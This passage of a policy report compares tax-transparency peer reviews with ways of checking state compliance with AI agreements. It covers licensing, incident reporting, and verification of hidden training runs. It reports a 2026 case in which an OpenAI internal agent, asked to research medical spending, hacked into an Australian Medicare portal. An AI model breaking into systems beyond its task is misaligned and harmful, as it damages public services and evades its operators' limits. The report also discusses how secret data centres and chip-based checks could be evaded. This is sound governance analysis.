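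The available figures for Switzerland show no sign that treaties led depositors to leave their money in place and start paying tax on it. Swiss banks withheld tax from EU residents' interest unless the customer agreed to declare it at home, and in 2011 French residents declared only about 10% of theirs. The declared share rose over time for many countries, but no faster for the 15 that had signed a treaty with Switzerland than for the 12 that had not.

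Havens had too many gaps in their treaty coverage in those years for this to be a fair test of the present system. *Exchange of Information and Bank Deposits in International Financial Centres* (O'Reilly, Parra Ramirez and Stemmer, 2019), written for the OECD, followed the same approach with data up to 2018, by which time the multilateral convention had closed most of the gaps and automatic exchange had begun. It reports that deposits in financial centres from customers other than banks fell by $410 billion, or 24%, between mid-2008 and early 2019.

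Their regressions cover 16 financial centres. The table gives the estimated change in deposits after each event, with all three events in the same model.

| Event | Without controls for each quarter | With controls for each quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Signing an agreement for exchange on request | −11% | −4%, not statistically significant |
| Announcing automatic exchange | −11% | −3%, not statistically significant |
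| Starting automatic exchange | −30% | −22% |

The effect of exchange on request almost disappears in the second column. One possible reason is that deposits were falling everywhere for other reasons, such as low interest rates. Another is that so many jurisdictions signed agreements at about the same time that the controls remove part of the real effect. The multilateral convention also linked many pairs of jurisdictions that had hardly any money to hide from each other, which lowers the average. When O'Reilly and colleagues use only data up to 2012, 2013 or 2014, they find that deposits fell by 9% to 10%, close to the earlier result, but the statistical evidence for this is weak.

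The study also compares deposits before and after March 2014, when 44 jurisdictions, including six of the financial centres in its data, jointly committed to automatic exchange. Until then, deposits held in these six centres by residents of the other committed countries had followed the same trend as other deposits. Over the next four quarters, they fell by about 11% more than the others. The size of the fall varied widely, from 53% in Guernsey and 27% in the Cayman Islands to no clear effect in Cyprus. This comparison is more convincing than the regressions, but it measures the response to a public promise of automatic exchange, not to exchange on request.

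Deposits are also an imperfect measure of compliance. Robert McCauley, an economist who discussed the paper at a BIS workshop, asked whether a fall in deposits is necessary or sufficient for people to pay more tax. A depositor can start declaring money without moving it out of Jersey, or can keep evading tax by moving it to another secretive place. McCauley (2019), in *Exchange of information and bank deposits in international financial centres*, adds that people hold money abroad for many other reasons. For example, a change in American deposit insurance charges moved about half a trillion dollars out of offshore deposits.

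O'Reilly and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say precisely how much of the decline is due to less evasion. Their stronger result for automatic exchange is in line with other studies, whose estimates range from 13% to 35%. It is also plausible, because a tax office needs some prior suspicion to make a request, while automatic exchange reveals accounts it didn't know about.

### Posing as customers

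Three political scientists, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman, tested what firms do in practice without asking any government. Between 2011 and 2012 they and their assistants invented 21 identities and wrote to firms that set up companies for clients, asking for a company with an untraceable owner. Some of the identities looked like ordinary customers, and others like corrupt officials or terrorist financiers. *Global Shell Games*, their report on the experiment, covers more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 firms in 182 countries. In a 2014 post about it on the Global Anticorruption Blog, Sharman explains that they were frustrated with how poorly others had measured the effect of policy in this area.

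International rules required these firms to establish who their customers were. Yet EGAP's *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, a summary by a network of researchers, reports that 48% of the replies did not ask for proper identification and 22% asked for no identity document at all. Firms in tax havens followed the rules much more often than firms in rich countries, and an untraceable company was about three times as hard to obtain in a tax haven as in a rich country. Firms in poor countries also often did better than those in rich ones.

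IFC Review's *Global Shell Games*, an article in a trade publication, names the Cayman Islands, the Bahamas and Jersey among the places that did well, and Britain, Australia, Canada and especially the United States among those that did badly. In the United States, 9.2% of all approaches produced an offer that broke the rules, so a customer would need about 11 attempts on average to get one, which a determined criminal could easily make by email. Unlike the 48%, the 9.2% also counts firms that refused or never replied.

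The forum's ratings did not show this difference. In 2013 it rated the United States, the Cayman Islands and the Bahamas all Largely Compliant overall. This was not necessarily a mistake, because the reviewers were assessing whether a tax authority could obtain ownership information from any source, whereas the researchers tested only whether one kind of firm asked for it. But if neither such a firm nor any other source identifies the customer, the authority will have no ownership information to send.

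Covert testing can reveal what firms do when they think no official is watching. Forum assessors do not try to buy a company, and the government knows about their visits in advance. An experiment also lets researchers study causes. For *Anonymous shell companies*, Allred, Findley and colleagues emailed 1,639 firms in 176 countries. They randomly chose some emails to mention international law, penalties or proper conduct, and compared the replies with those to a neutral version. Any consistent difference must then come from the wording.

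*Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (2014), the researchers' own summary, reports that firms made fewer offers when an email raised the risk of terrorism or mentioned the American tax authority. This suggests that fear of enforcement can affect a firm's conduct, but it does not show that a government reacts the same way to a bad rating from its peers.

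The method also has limits. A firm that made an offer by email might still have asked for documents before completing the sale. The experiment also could not show whether a competent authority would answer a foreign request, and its results are old, so they are weak evidence of current practice. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) combines repeated tests with a record of how countries' rules changed from 1990 to 2015. Repeating a covert test before and after a peer review would show whether firms had changed their conduct along with the law.

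### What the revenue total counts

The forum's best-known claim of success is that voluntary disclosure programmes, offshore investigations and related measures have brought in at least EUR 135 billion since 2009, by the OECD's count. Under a disclosure programme, taxpayers report hidden assets themselves, usually in return for lower penalties. According to the OECD's report on the forum's first ten years, the total includes interest and penalties as well as tax, and over a million people had come forward by 2019.

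Most of the money came early. The total was about EUR 85 billion in July 2017, before the first automatic exchanges under the new standard, and EUR 102 billion in 2019. It has grown more slowly since. One would expect this from disclosure programmes, because a taxpayer can reveal an old account only once. The timing also suggests that many people came forward because they expected their banks to start reporting them. *Implementation of tax transparency initiative delivering concrete and impressive results*, an OECD statement republished by Austaxpolicy, links EUR 95 billion to voluntary disclosure in the period before automatic exchange.

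Requests accounted for a small part of this. In 2019 the Cayman Compass, a newspaper, reported an OECD figure of nearly EUR 7.5 billion for exchange on request, about 7% of the total at the time. Requests seem to have become more important since the wave of disclosures passed. AIA's *Global Forum Members Raise £18.3bn in Extra Tax Revenue* (2024) reports that thirteen Asian jurisdictions collected EUR 1.5 billion through requests in 2023 and EUR 277 million through automatic exchange. Even these two amounts are hard to separate, since automatic exchange can prompt a request.

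Developing countries have identified EUR 48 billion of the total, and 70% of the EUR 4 billion reported for 2024, according to the OECD's *Global Forum's tax transparency capacity-building programme reaches new heights in 2025*. This partly answers the complaint that they gain little from the forum's work, but the gains are uneven. African countries have identified EUR 4.6 billion since 2009 and Latin American countries EUR 27.8 billion, according to the OECD's *Continued progress on transparency and exchange of information for tax purposes* (2026).

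The figures come from the tax authorities themselves, and some keep better records than others. The OECD's *Five years of shared efforts to advance tax transparency bring concrete benefits* (2025) notes that Latin American countries do not yet systematically monitor how exchange affects their revenue, so their total may be too low. Figures may also be too high, because an auditor may identify tax that a court later cancels or that the taxpayer never pays, and because some of the money would have come in without any exchange.

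The EUR 135 billion total is also modest compared with the wealth held offshore, and it does not show what share of evasion has ended. In 2011, when the total was almost EUR 14 billion, Johannesen and Zucman estimated that it represented about $350 billion in disclosed assets, compared with roughly $6 trillion that households probably held in havens.

### The problem of attribution

In 2010, while the forum was conducting its reviews, the United States passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act, which makes foreign banks report their American customers or face a tax on payments from the United States. During the same period, leaks gave tax offices the names of account holders, and prosecutors pursued banks. O'Reilly and colleagues cite research on American enforcement that led about 60,000 people to disclose accounts worth around $120 billion, which could have happened without the peer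 reviews.

On 29 August 2013 the American and Swiss governments announced a programme for Swiss banks that had helped Americans evade tax. On 5 and 6 September the G20 endorsed automatic exchange. Foreign deposits in Switzerland then fell sharply, but the announcements were only days apart, so quarterly data cannot show which one depositors were reacting to. The financial crisis causes a similar problem, because more than half of the 24% decline in deposits took place between mid-2008 and mid-2011.

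The forum's wide membership makes the effect of its reviews harder to measure. It reviews all the main financial centres, which leaves few similar unreviewed jurisdictions to compare them with. But it reviewed them at different times, so a researcher could compare deposits or company formations before and after each report. Such a study would have to check that the order of the reviews did not depend on how far each jurisdiction had already reformed.

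Both deposit studies measure the effect of agreements, not what a rating adds. A review probably makes an agreement more threatening to evaders, since a treaty is of little use if the competent authority cannot obtain bank records. Johannesen and Zucman found that havens that signed a larger number of compliant treaties lost more deposits, but the relationship also held when they counted every treaty, including those that reviewers had rejected or not yet examined. Depositors may therefore have reacted to the signature without waiting for the review, though the evidence is weak because the comparison covers fewer than 20 havens.

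## What AI agreements require of states and how compliance is checked

When the Global Forum began its reviews, its members had already committed to exchanging tax information, so reviewers could check whether they were keeping that commitment. International agreement on AI is at an earlier stage. Governments have signed the first binding treaty on AI, but it is not yet in force. The OECD's reporting scheme is voluntary and covers companies, not governments. Stricter duties, such as licensing AI developers or stopping dangerous training, are still proposals at the international level.

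### The Council of Europe convention

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law (Council of Europe, 2024) requires each party to have laws or other measures that keep the development and use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened the convention for signature on 5 September 2024.

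Some of the convention's duties are fairly concrete. People must be able to complain to an authority about an AI system that significantly affects their human rights, and must have enough information to contest its decisions. Governments must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and document risks. They must also require tests before a system's first use, but only "where appropriate". They must consider whether to ban certain uses, but the convention leaves the decision to them.

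A party must apply the convention to its public authorities and to companies that act on their behalf. For other companies, it can either apply the same rules or take "other appropriate measures" to address the risks. The EU has chosen the first option, through its AI Act, and Ukraine has chosen the second.

The convention has wide exemptions. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. It also mostly exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, so it might not apply to a company that trained a dangerous model and kept it in its own laboratory.

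The convention had 21 signatories by its second anniversary, including Canada, Japan, Switzerland and the United States, according to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026). China was not among the 11 non-member states that helped to draft it. Signing alone does not bind a government to the convention's duties. The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). At the start of September, this was still the only ratification recorded in the Dutch government's log of the treaty, Overheid.nl's *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie*.

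The convention enters into force at least three months after five ratifications, including three by Council of Europe member states, according to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU does not count towards the three because it is not a member state. Even if four more governments had ratified in early September, the convention could not enter into force before January 2027. Some signatories may take much longer to ratify, as the United States has with agreements on tax information.

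### What the convention's follow-up lacks

Once the convention is in force, a Conference of the Parties, made up of representatives of every party, will oversee how governments carry it out. Each party must report to it within two years of joining and periodically after that. Each must also have at least one domestic body that oversees compliance independently and has the powers, expertise and resources to do so. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, this body may sit inside a government department as long as it is functionally independent.

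The convention's main weakness is that it does not provide for anyone to check what governments report. It has no assessors, visits, questionnaires for other parties or ratings, and it does not require governments to publish their reports. State S could write that its oversight body has all the staff it needs, and nobody would be responsible for checking whether this was true. The Conference also has no fixed meeting dates, and its recommendations are not legally binding, though the Global Forum's are not binding either.

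The Conference could fill some of these gaps, because it decides the format of the reports and the process for handling them. It can also hold public hearings and propose ways to bring in experts. But it must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus, which the explanatory report defines as the absence of sustained objection. One government that kept objecting could therefore probably keep peer assessment out of the rules, whereas no single jurisdiction can block a report in the Global Forum. The rules are due within a year of the convention's entry into force, so it is too early to say how demanding the follow-up will be.

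### The Hiroshima reporting framework

In 2023 the G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. In 2024 the G7 asked the OECD to find ways of monitoring how organisations applied the code (OECD, *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process*, 2024). This led to a questionnaire on how organisations manage the risks of their AI systems, which launched on 7 February 2025 (OECD, *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*). Nineteen organisations took part in the first round (OECD, *A milestone in international AI transparency*).

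The OECD (2026) launched a second version in May 2026. It has a simpler format for small companies and separate questions for organisations that develop models, those that build applications and those that only use them. It also covers AI agents. More than 50 organisations had pledged to report, including Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and a preparatory school. Anthropic and Google were not on the list.

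The OECD publishes the answers in full under each organisation's name, which gives companies some reason not to exaggerate. But it warns that taking part does not count as compliance with any other framework. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* adds that the OECD does not endorse or certify the companies it lists.

Meltzer, Mir Teijeiro and colleagues (2026), writing for the Brookings Institution, a think tank, examined the first round of reports and found that documenting their practices was useful to companies internally and externally. That may encourage more companies to report, but it is not evidence that the reports are accurate or that the companies' models are safer. The scheme resembles the self-assessments that the Global Forum relied on before 2021, except that those came after an independent review.

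Other international work on AI does involve governments, but mostly for different purposes. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel to summarise research on AI and a forum for governments to discuss its regulation. Neither has the task of rating individual states. Several governments have also founded AI safety institutes, which form an international network and mainly test models. In 2024, for example, the American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release. Such a test can show what a model can do, but not whether either government regulates its AI companies well.

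### The duties in stricter proposals

A stricter treaty would specify what governments must demand of AI developers. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, suggest three kinds of licence:

- **For large models.** A developer would need a licence to train or release any model that took more than a set amount of computation, for example 10²⁴ operations. Before training, it would have to tell the regulator what data, methods and hardware it planned to use. The developer or an outside party would then assess the risks.
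- **For AI companies.** A company that trains models above some level of computation would have to show that its systems are secure and that it has followed the rules in the past.
- **For data centres.** An operator with more than, say, 1,000 advanced chips would have to account for every chip it bought and report customers who train large models. It could not sell computing power to unlicensed developers.

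The licences reinforce each other, because a developer that avoids the regulator still needs a data centre. But a developer could split its training between several small data centres, each below the limit. Regulators would also have to revise the limits regularly, since better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less computation.

A treaty could also make governments report serious incidents to each other. The Council of Europe convention already requires parties to share relevant information about significant risks, including those that arise in research, but only "as appropriate". A firmer rule would define a serious incident and set a deadline for reporting it.

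The most demanding duty would be to stop certain training. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposed agreements, recommends a "conditional" treaty, which would let development continue under supervision but require governments to halt it if the risks became unacceptable. Governments may find this easier to accept than an immediate ban, but they would still have to agree on when the risks had become unacceptable, possibly while their own companies were in the lead.

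### Certifying jurisdictions

Trager and colleagues also propose that states set up an International AI Organization to make governments carry out such duties. It would certify jurisdictions, not companies or individual models, by examining whether each jurisdiction had written the international standards into its law and whether it could reliably enforce them. These two tests resemble Phase 1 and Phase 2 of the tax reviews. The proposal covers only civilian AI, so it excludes systems that states build for sensitive purposes such as defence and intelligence.

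Members would refuse goods if AI from an uncertified jurisdiction had been used anywhere in their supply chain, and they could also stop exporting advanced chips to that jurisdiction. State S would therefore have to regulate its developers properly if it wanted to sell AI products to members.

In the stronger version of the proposal, a jurisdiction could keep its certificate only if its own law contained these restrictions. Trager and colleagues argue that this would reduce a common problem with sanctions, that each government would rather leave the cost of imposing them to others. The sanctions would apply automatically, and a government would have to change its law to avoid imposing them. However, states would find such an agreement harder to accept at the start, and if a major market left, others might follow.

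The proposed organisation does not exist. Trager, Kreps and Harack, who describe it in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, do not expect every country to join at once. They suggest that a few major players could begin and use their trade policies to draw in the rest.

#### The precedents

The proposal draws on three existing systems. In each, an international body assesses states and leaves the penalties to others.

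| Body | What it assesses | What can happen to a state that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | How well states oversee aviation safety | The United States can ban its airlines from American airports |
| International Maritime Organization (IMO) | Whether states apply international shipping rules | Foreign ports can detain its ships or refuse them entry |
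| FATF | Laws against money laundering, and their results | The FATF can put it on a public "grey" or "black" list |

As evidence that such systems work, Trager and colleagues cite a fall in civil aviation accidents from 41 in 1944, when the ICAO was founded, to 23 in 2019, even though passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. But aircraft, engines and navigation also improved enormously, so the ICAO's work explains only part of the fall. They also report that 76% of countries complied with the FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. Better compliance does not necessarily mean less money laundering, which they acknowledge is hard to measure.

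Aviation rules are also easier to enforce than AI rules, because an aircraft has to land, so American officials know which country's airline is arriving and can turn it away. Anyone can copy an AI model over the internet, and a customs officer cannot tell whether an engineer used a foreign model to design a pump. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export controls would have to evolve. The restriction on chips looks much more practical than the one on imports.

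A second difference is who would be under pressure. The United States can use its huge aviation market to enforce safety standards on smaller countries. In AI, the United States and China are the leading developers, so their compliance matters most, but they are also the hardest to threaten with the loss of trade.

The proposal relies on a certificate that a jurisdiction either has or lacks. This is clearer than the Global Forum's four grades, but if a major economy needs the certificate to trade freely, assessors will be under great pressure to overlook that economy's faults.

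#### Secrecy, small states and trade law

An inspector who examines a leading AI company might learn how to build its models. To protect such trade secrets, Trager and colleagues want domestic regulators to deal with the companies, while the international body deals mainly with the regulators. The tax reviews protect taxpayers in a similar way, because assessors generally do not see the requests for information. However, the international AI body would depend on the regulators for most of its evidence.

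Smaller states may not be able to afford a skilled AI regulator. They could ask the international body to monitor companies for them, though they would still have to punish violations themselves. Monitoring by the body might also be more convincing than a state's own assurances. Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), compared the agency's work to lift inspections, which would be less credible if the building's owner did them. The body could also help states improve their regulation. After the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train officials.

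The trade restrictions would have to comply with World Trade Organization rules, which allow exceptions for safety and essential security. A government might still have to show that its restrictions were necessary and that no milder measure was reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think well-designed restrictions would probably comply, especially if they followed an international standard.

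Two later works on AI governance, *International Agreements on AI Safety* and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), cite the proposal.

### Checking institutions and checking machines

Reviewers can check compliance with some duties by reading laws and questioning regulators, as the Global Forum does. Other duties concern what happens inside a data centre, so someone has to examine the chips, the models or the records of their use. Most of the proposed duties require both kinds of check.

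| Duty of the state | What a review of laws and regulators can establish | What requires a technical check |
|---|---|---|
| License large models | Whether developers need a licence and how the regulator grants it | Whether anyone has trained a large model without one |
| Register data centres | Whether a register exists and inspectors check it | Whether the register leaves out any large groups of chips |
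| Report incidents | Whether developers must report them and the regulator passes the reports on | Whether a developer has hidden an incident |
| Have models tested | Whether qualified testers examine them before release | Whether a model has a dangerous ability |
| Stop prohibited training | Whether the law bans it and the regulator can order a halt | Whether the training has actually stopped |

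Trager and colleagues would combine the two kinds of check. Under their licensing scheme, a domestic regulator could verify by technical means that a developer had trained its model on the hardware it declared. International reviewers would then only need to check that the regulator had the equipment, staff and powers to do this, and used them. This arrangement is reasonable if the state wants to catch developers who break the rules. But if the state is secretly helping one of them, even a competent regulator may report nothing, so other states will need evidence from elsewhere.

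Chips are the most promising source of such evidence because, unlike algorithms and data, a chip can be in only one place at a time. Trager and colleagues suggest that the international body could track who owns AI chips and where they are, much as the IAEA helps to track nuclear material. If State S imported 50,000 chips and its data centres declared only 30,000, reviewers could ask about the other 20,000. The records would not show what those chips were computing.

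Even a complete chip register would be less useful once a model has been trained. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so someone who stole a copy could run it in a data centre too small to need a licence. Security rules for developers would therefore matter as much as the register, and reviewers would have to find out whether those rules could stop a capable thief.

Military AI is the hardest case for both methods. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) leaves defence out of its survey of national rules because governments often do not publish their defence rules, so a researcher cannot tell a secret rule from a missing one. Official reviewers would have the same difficulty unless governments showed them the secret rules. Governments are also unlikely to let foreign inspectors examine the computers their armed forces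 use. The Council of Europe convention and the certification proposal avoid the problem by excluding military systems, but a treaty banning dangerous training that did the same would leave governments free to carry out that training themselves.

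## Applying the tax review model to AI obligations

No international body yet reviews how states carry out AI obligations in the way that the Global Forum reviews tax cooperation. The review below is an invented example that shows where the Forum's method would fit and where it would fail, and no government or organisation has proposed it. The example assumes a treaty that requires each state to license the developers of the most capable models and to report serious incidents to the states they affect. State S hosts three of these developers, and State R runs public services that their models could damage.

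### An illustrative review

Incident reports can fail at the same three points as tax requests. State R cannot repair a hacked website if the developer never noticed the attack, the regulator in State S never heard about it, or nobody told State R. The table adapts the three parts of the tax standard to AI. The 72-hour deadline is only an example.

| Illustrative requirement | Phase 1: questions about the law | Phase 2: evidence of practice |
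|---|---|---|
| A.1 Developers need a licence to train or use a model above a set level, and must keep records of its training and tests | Does the duty cover models that a company uses only internally? Does it cover the government's own projects? | Licence files, and chip purchases compared with declared data centres |
| A.2 Developers must monitor their models and log serious incidents, including near misses | Does the law define a serious incident? Must developers search old logs? | A sample of logs, with a second search by an outside expert |
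| B.1 The regulator can demand records, enter data centres and test models | Can a company refuse by claiming a trade secret? | Inspections, staff numbers, and how long companies take to comply |
| B.2 Employees can safely report violations to the regulator | Does the law override confidentiality agreements? | The number of reports, and what the regulator did about them |
| C.1 The regulator tells affected states within 72 hours after the developer discovers an incident | May the regulator share the details with any affected state? | Dates of discovery, notice and receipt, compared with the affected states' accounts |
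| C.2 Each state has a contact point that works day and night and keeps notices confidential | Does the law name one? | Unannounced test messages |

Suppose assessors review State S and reach these findings:

| Requirement | Law | Practice | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.1 | In place | Three licensed developers and no sign of unlicensed training | Compliant |
| A.2 | In place | One developer searches its old logs only once a year | Largely Compliant |
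| B.1 | In place | The regulator has never tested a model that a company uses only internally | Largely Compliant |
| B.2 | Needs improvement | The law protects employees but not contractors | Largely Compliant |
| C.1 | In place | Of two notices, one took 50 hours and the other 29 days | Partially Compliant |
| C.2 | In place | The contact point answered every test message within an hour | Compliant |

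Under the Global Forum's guidelines, State S would probably be rated Largely Compliant overall. Most of the report would be useful. It would recommend that the legislature protect contractors and that the regulator start testing internal models, and State R would learn from it that notices from State S can be very late.

The A.1 rating is the weak point. State S is rated Compliant because its licence files are in order and the assessors found no sign of unlicensed training. If its government were secretly training an unlicensed model in a closed military data centre, the assessors would probably have read the same files and given the same rating.

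### Hidden training runs

A tax office knows whether another state has answered its requests, so it can report this in a peer review. Peers would mostly have nothing to report about AI licensing, because when a state trains a model in secret, no other state is waiting for a reply from it.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to check that a state's declared uses of computing power follow the rules, and that the state has no large undeclared uses. A state that wants to cheat will choose the method least likely to be detected, so a system of checks is only about as reliable as its weakest part. Peer review could help with the first task but would do little for the second, and a reviewed state that wanted to cheat would know to do so through undeclared uses.

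How much a state could hide depends on the size of the site. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates what outsiders could detect if nobody tried to conceal anything. It measures sites in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia AI chip.

| Size in H100 equivalents | What outsiders could see | Detection from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Large cooling equipment, unusual for a building of that size, and a constant load of about 10 megawatts | Mostly possible, chiefly by satellite |
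| 1,000 | Cooling units like those on hospitals and supermarkets | Much harder |
| 100 | Very little, since the whole site fits into a 12-metre container | Close to impossible |

If a state actively conceals its sites, satellites cannot rule out hidden ones of 10,000 to 100,000 equivalents, though those near the upper end would be hard to hide. This estimate comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. States might also hide sites in less obvious places. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether a state could train large models under the sea, and whether heat, sound or cameras would reveal the site.

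The smaller sites matter because of where a treaty might set its limit. Trager and colleagues gave 10²⁴ operations as an example of a threshold for licensing. If an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, then 1,000 of them need

10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds,

or about 29 days. A developer could therefore cross that threshold within a month in a building that looks like any other from above. The largest current models take far more computation, which makes them harder to hide, but better algorithms keep reducing the amount that a given ability requires.

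Technical inspection is the obvious remedy, and inspectors could use chip records to decide where to look. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, public sources link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the company that owns them. They think further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. If a treaty also tracked every new chip from the few factories that can make them, inspectors would need to search for hidden sites only when a state joined. A peer review could check whether State S keeps such records properly, but inspectors would still have to enter the building and count the chips.

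Whistleblowers could reveal projects that satellites cannot detect. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 ways to check whether states obey limits on AI research, many of which would also work for limits on training. One model is the American securities regulator, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests that offering asylum to the whistleblower's family might also help. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A commercial developer with thousands of employees would find it hard to keep a secret for long, though a small military team might manage it.

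Inspectors could also test data centres covertly by posing as customers who want to rent chips for an unlicensed training run, much as researchers once posed as customers of firms that set up companies. This would show whether data centres in State S check who their customers are, but it would not expose a project run by State S itself. The treaty would have to permit such tests, because inspectors might otherwise be breaking local law.

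Finally, other states could ask for an inspection. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) relies mainly on its parties to supply intelligence about violations, and also provides for challenge inspections. This is a form of peer input, but few states have the satellites and agents to gather such intelligence.

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows challenge inspections at short notice at any site in a member state, with no right of refusal. According to Scher, no state has ever requested one, perhaps because doing so amounts to publicly accusing another government. An automatic trigger would remove the need for an accuser. For example, an AI treaty could require an inspection whenever a state's declared data centres held 10% fewer chips than its import records implied. However, smuggled chips would not set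 off the trigger, because they would not appear in those records.

### Incident notices and the Medicare breach

Incident reports are much closer to tax requests, because the affected state can say when and what it was told. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

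| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent, which someone had asked to research medical spending, hacks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach after a retrospective review of billions of runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
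| 11 September | The agency's cybersecurity staff find the email | 84 |
| About 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute | 92 |

A tax authority that answered a request in 83 days would meet the 90-day mark, but 83 days is far too long for a break-in, since other attackers could presumably have used the same weakness in the meantime. The harm seems to have been small. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described the direct implications as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

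Reviewers applying the illustrative requirements would have found several separate faults. The 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email would clearly fail C.1. But the 54 days before that would not count, because the deadline runs from discovery. Such a deadline gives developers a reason not to look very hard, so the duty to monitor in A.2 matters just as much.

Part of the delay was in Australia, where the email took nine days to get from a public inbox to the people who needed it. Tax requests were held up in Ghana in a similar way. Requirement C.2 covers such delays.

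The agent was also internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. A licensing rule that applied only when a company released a model would not have covered it.

A peer review could not have faulted anyone for reporting an AI breach late, because there was no reporting deadline. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that reporting such breaches was voluntary and that they would welcome a law requiring it, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026).

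With a deadline in place, reviewers could compare Australia's dates with those of the developer's home regulator, much as tax assessors cross-check two accounts of the same request. But State R always knows that it has sent a request, whereas Australia did not know that anyone had broken into its portal. If OpenAI had never searched its old logs, Australia would have told the reviewers that it had no complaints. A lack of complaints would therefore be even weaker evidence here than it is in tax reviews.

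The best remedy is probably for outside experts to search a random sample of each developer's logs. The sample would show whether the developer's own searches work, though it could easily miss a single break-in among billions of runs. If the experts found five serious incidents in a small sample and the developer had reported none, State S would have to explain the discrepancy.

Baker and colleagues suggest treating a host government's or cloud provider's failure to report a violation as a possible sign of complicity, since either can usually detect a violation sooner than an international inspector can. That seems reasonable for repeated failures but harsh for a single one, since OpenAI took up to 54 days to identify the Medicare breach despite having all its own logs.

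### Models that change faster than reviews

Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks in autumn 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). At that rate, it would release about 89 during the three years that a tax review examines. The tax procedure takes at least eight more months to produce a report, so the oldest evidence would concern models that the company had replaced dozens of times.

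This comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem. Gemini 4 Neon, the fourth of these models, scored only one point higher than its predecessor on the tester's main index. A review of a state also examines the regulator and its powers, which change much more slowly than the models do. If State S gave its regulator the right to enter data centres in 2027, the regulator will probably still have that right in 2030. The evidence that goes out of date is about whether the regulator's tests still detect dangerous abilities and whether the licensing threshold still covers the right models.

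In an AI review, assessors could therefore examine the law and the regulator's powers every few years. Between these assessments, reviewers would use quarterly reports from State S to monitor anything they can count, such as licences, incidents, chips and days to notify. The Global Forum's desk-based monitoring has been good at detecting slow replies, which suggests that similar monitoring would detect slow notices. The Forum's monitoring has been less good at judging supervision, and reviewers could not tell from the quarterly figures whether the regulator's tests were useful.

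To learn about a new model before its release rather than three years afterwards, the international body might need people on site. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Scher proposes something similar for AI, with auditors from the international body working permanently inside the riskiest organisations. Inspectors who spend years in one company may come to share its views, so the body would have to rotate them. A government that resists a four-day visit from foreign officials is also unlikely to welcome permanent inspectors.

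Thematic reviews would suit risks that appear suddenly. After the Medicare breach, for example, reviewers could have asked every state with a leading developer how it supervised agents that companies use internally. The Global Forum's version would be too slow for this because it needs so much preparation, but its rules contain a useful shortcut. According to the OECD, reviewers can start with provisional criteria and refine them after completing enough cases. An AI treaty could go further and authorise reviews in advance, so that one would start within a month of any serious incident affecting two or more states.

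### Secrecy

Tax assessors can do their work without seeing taxpayers' files, because they can learn most of what they need from dates, laws and what the partners report. In an AI review, the same approach would work for incident notices and the regulator's legal powers, but not for judging whether a model is safe enough to license, because that depends on the model itself. A developer has good reason to keep foreign officials away from the model, since anyone who copied its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, could run it without paying to train it.

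One remedy is to test the model without revealing its secrets. With "confidential computing", a security feature of some chips, the developer and the inspectors first agree on a test program. The developer then supplies the model in encrypted form, and the chip runs the program and outputs only a short result, such as pass or fail. Baker and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, but they expect that skilled attackers could defeat current versions. More generally, they think methods that rely on chips or attached devices can be circumvented until research has made substantial progress.

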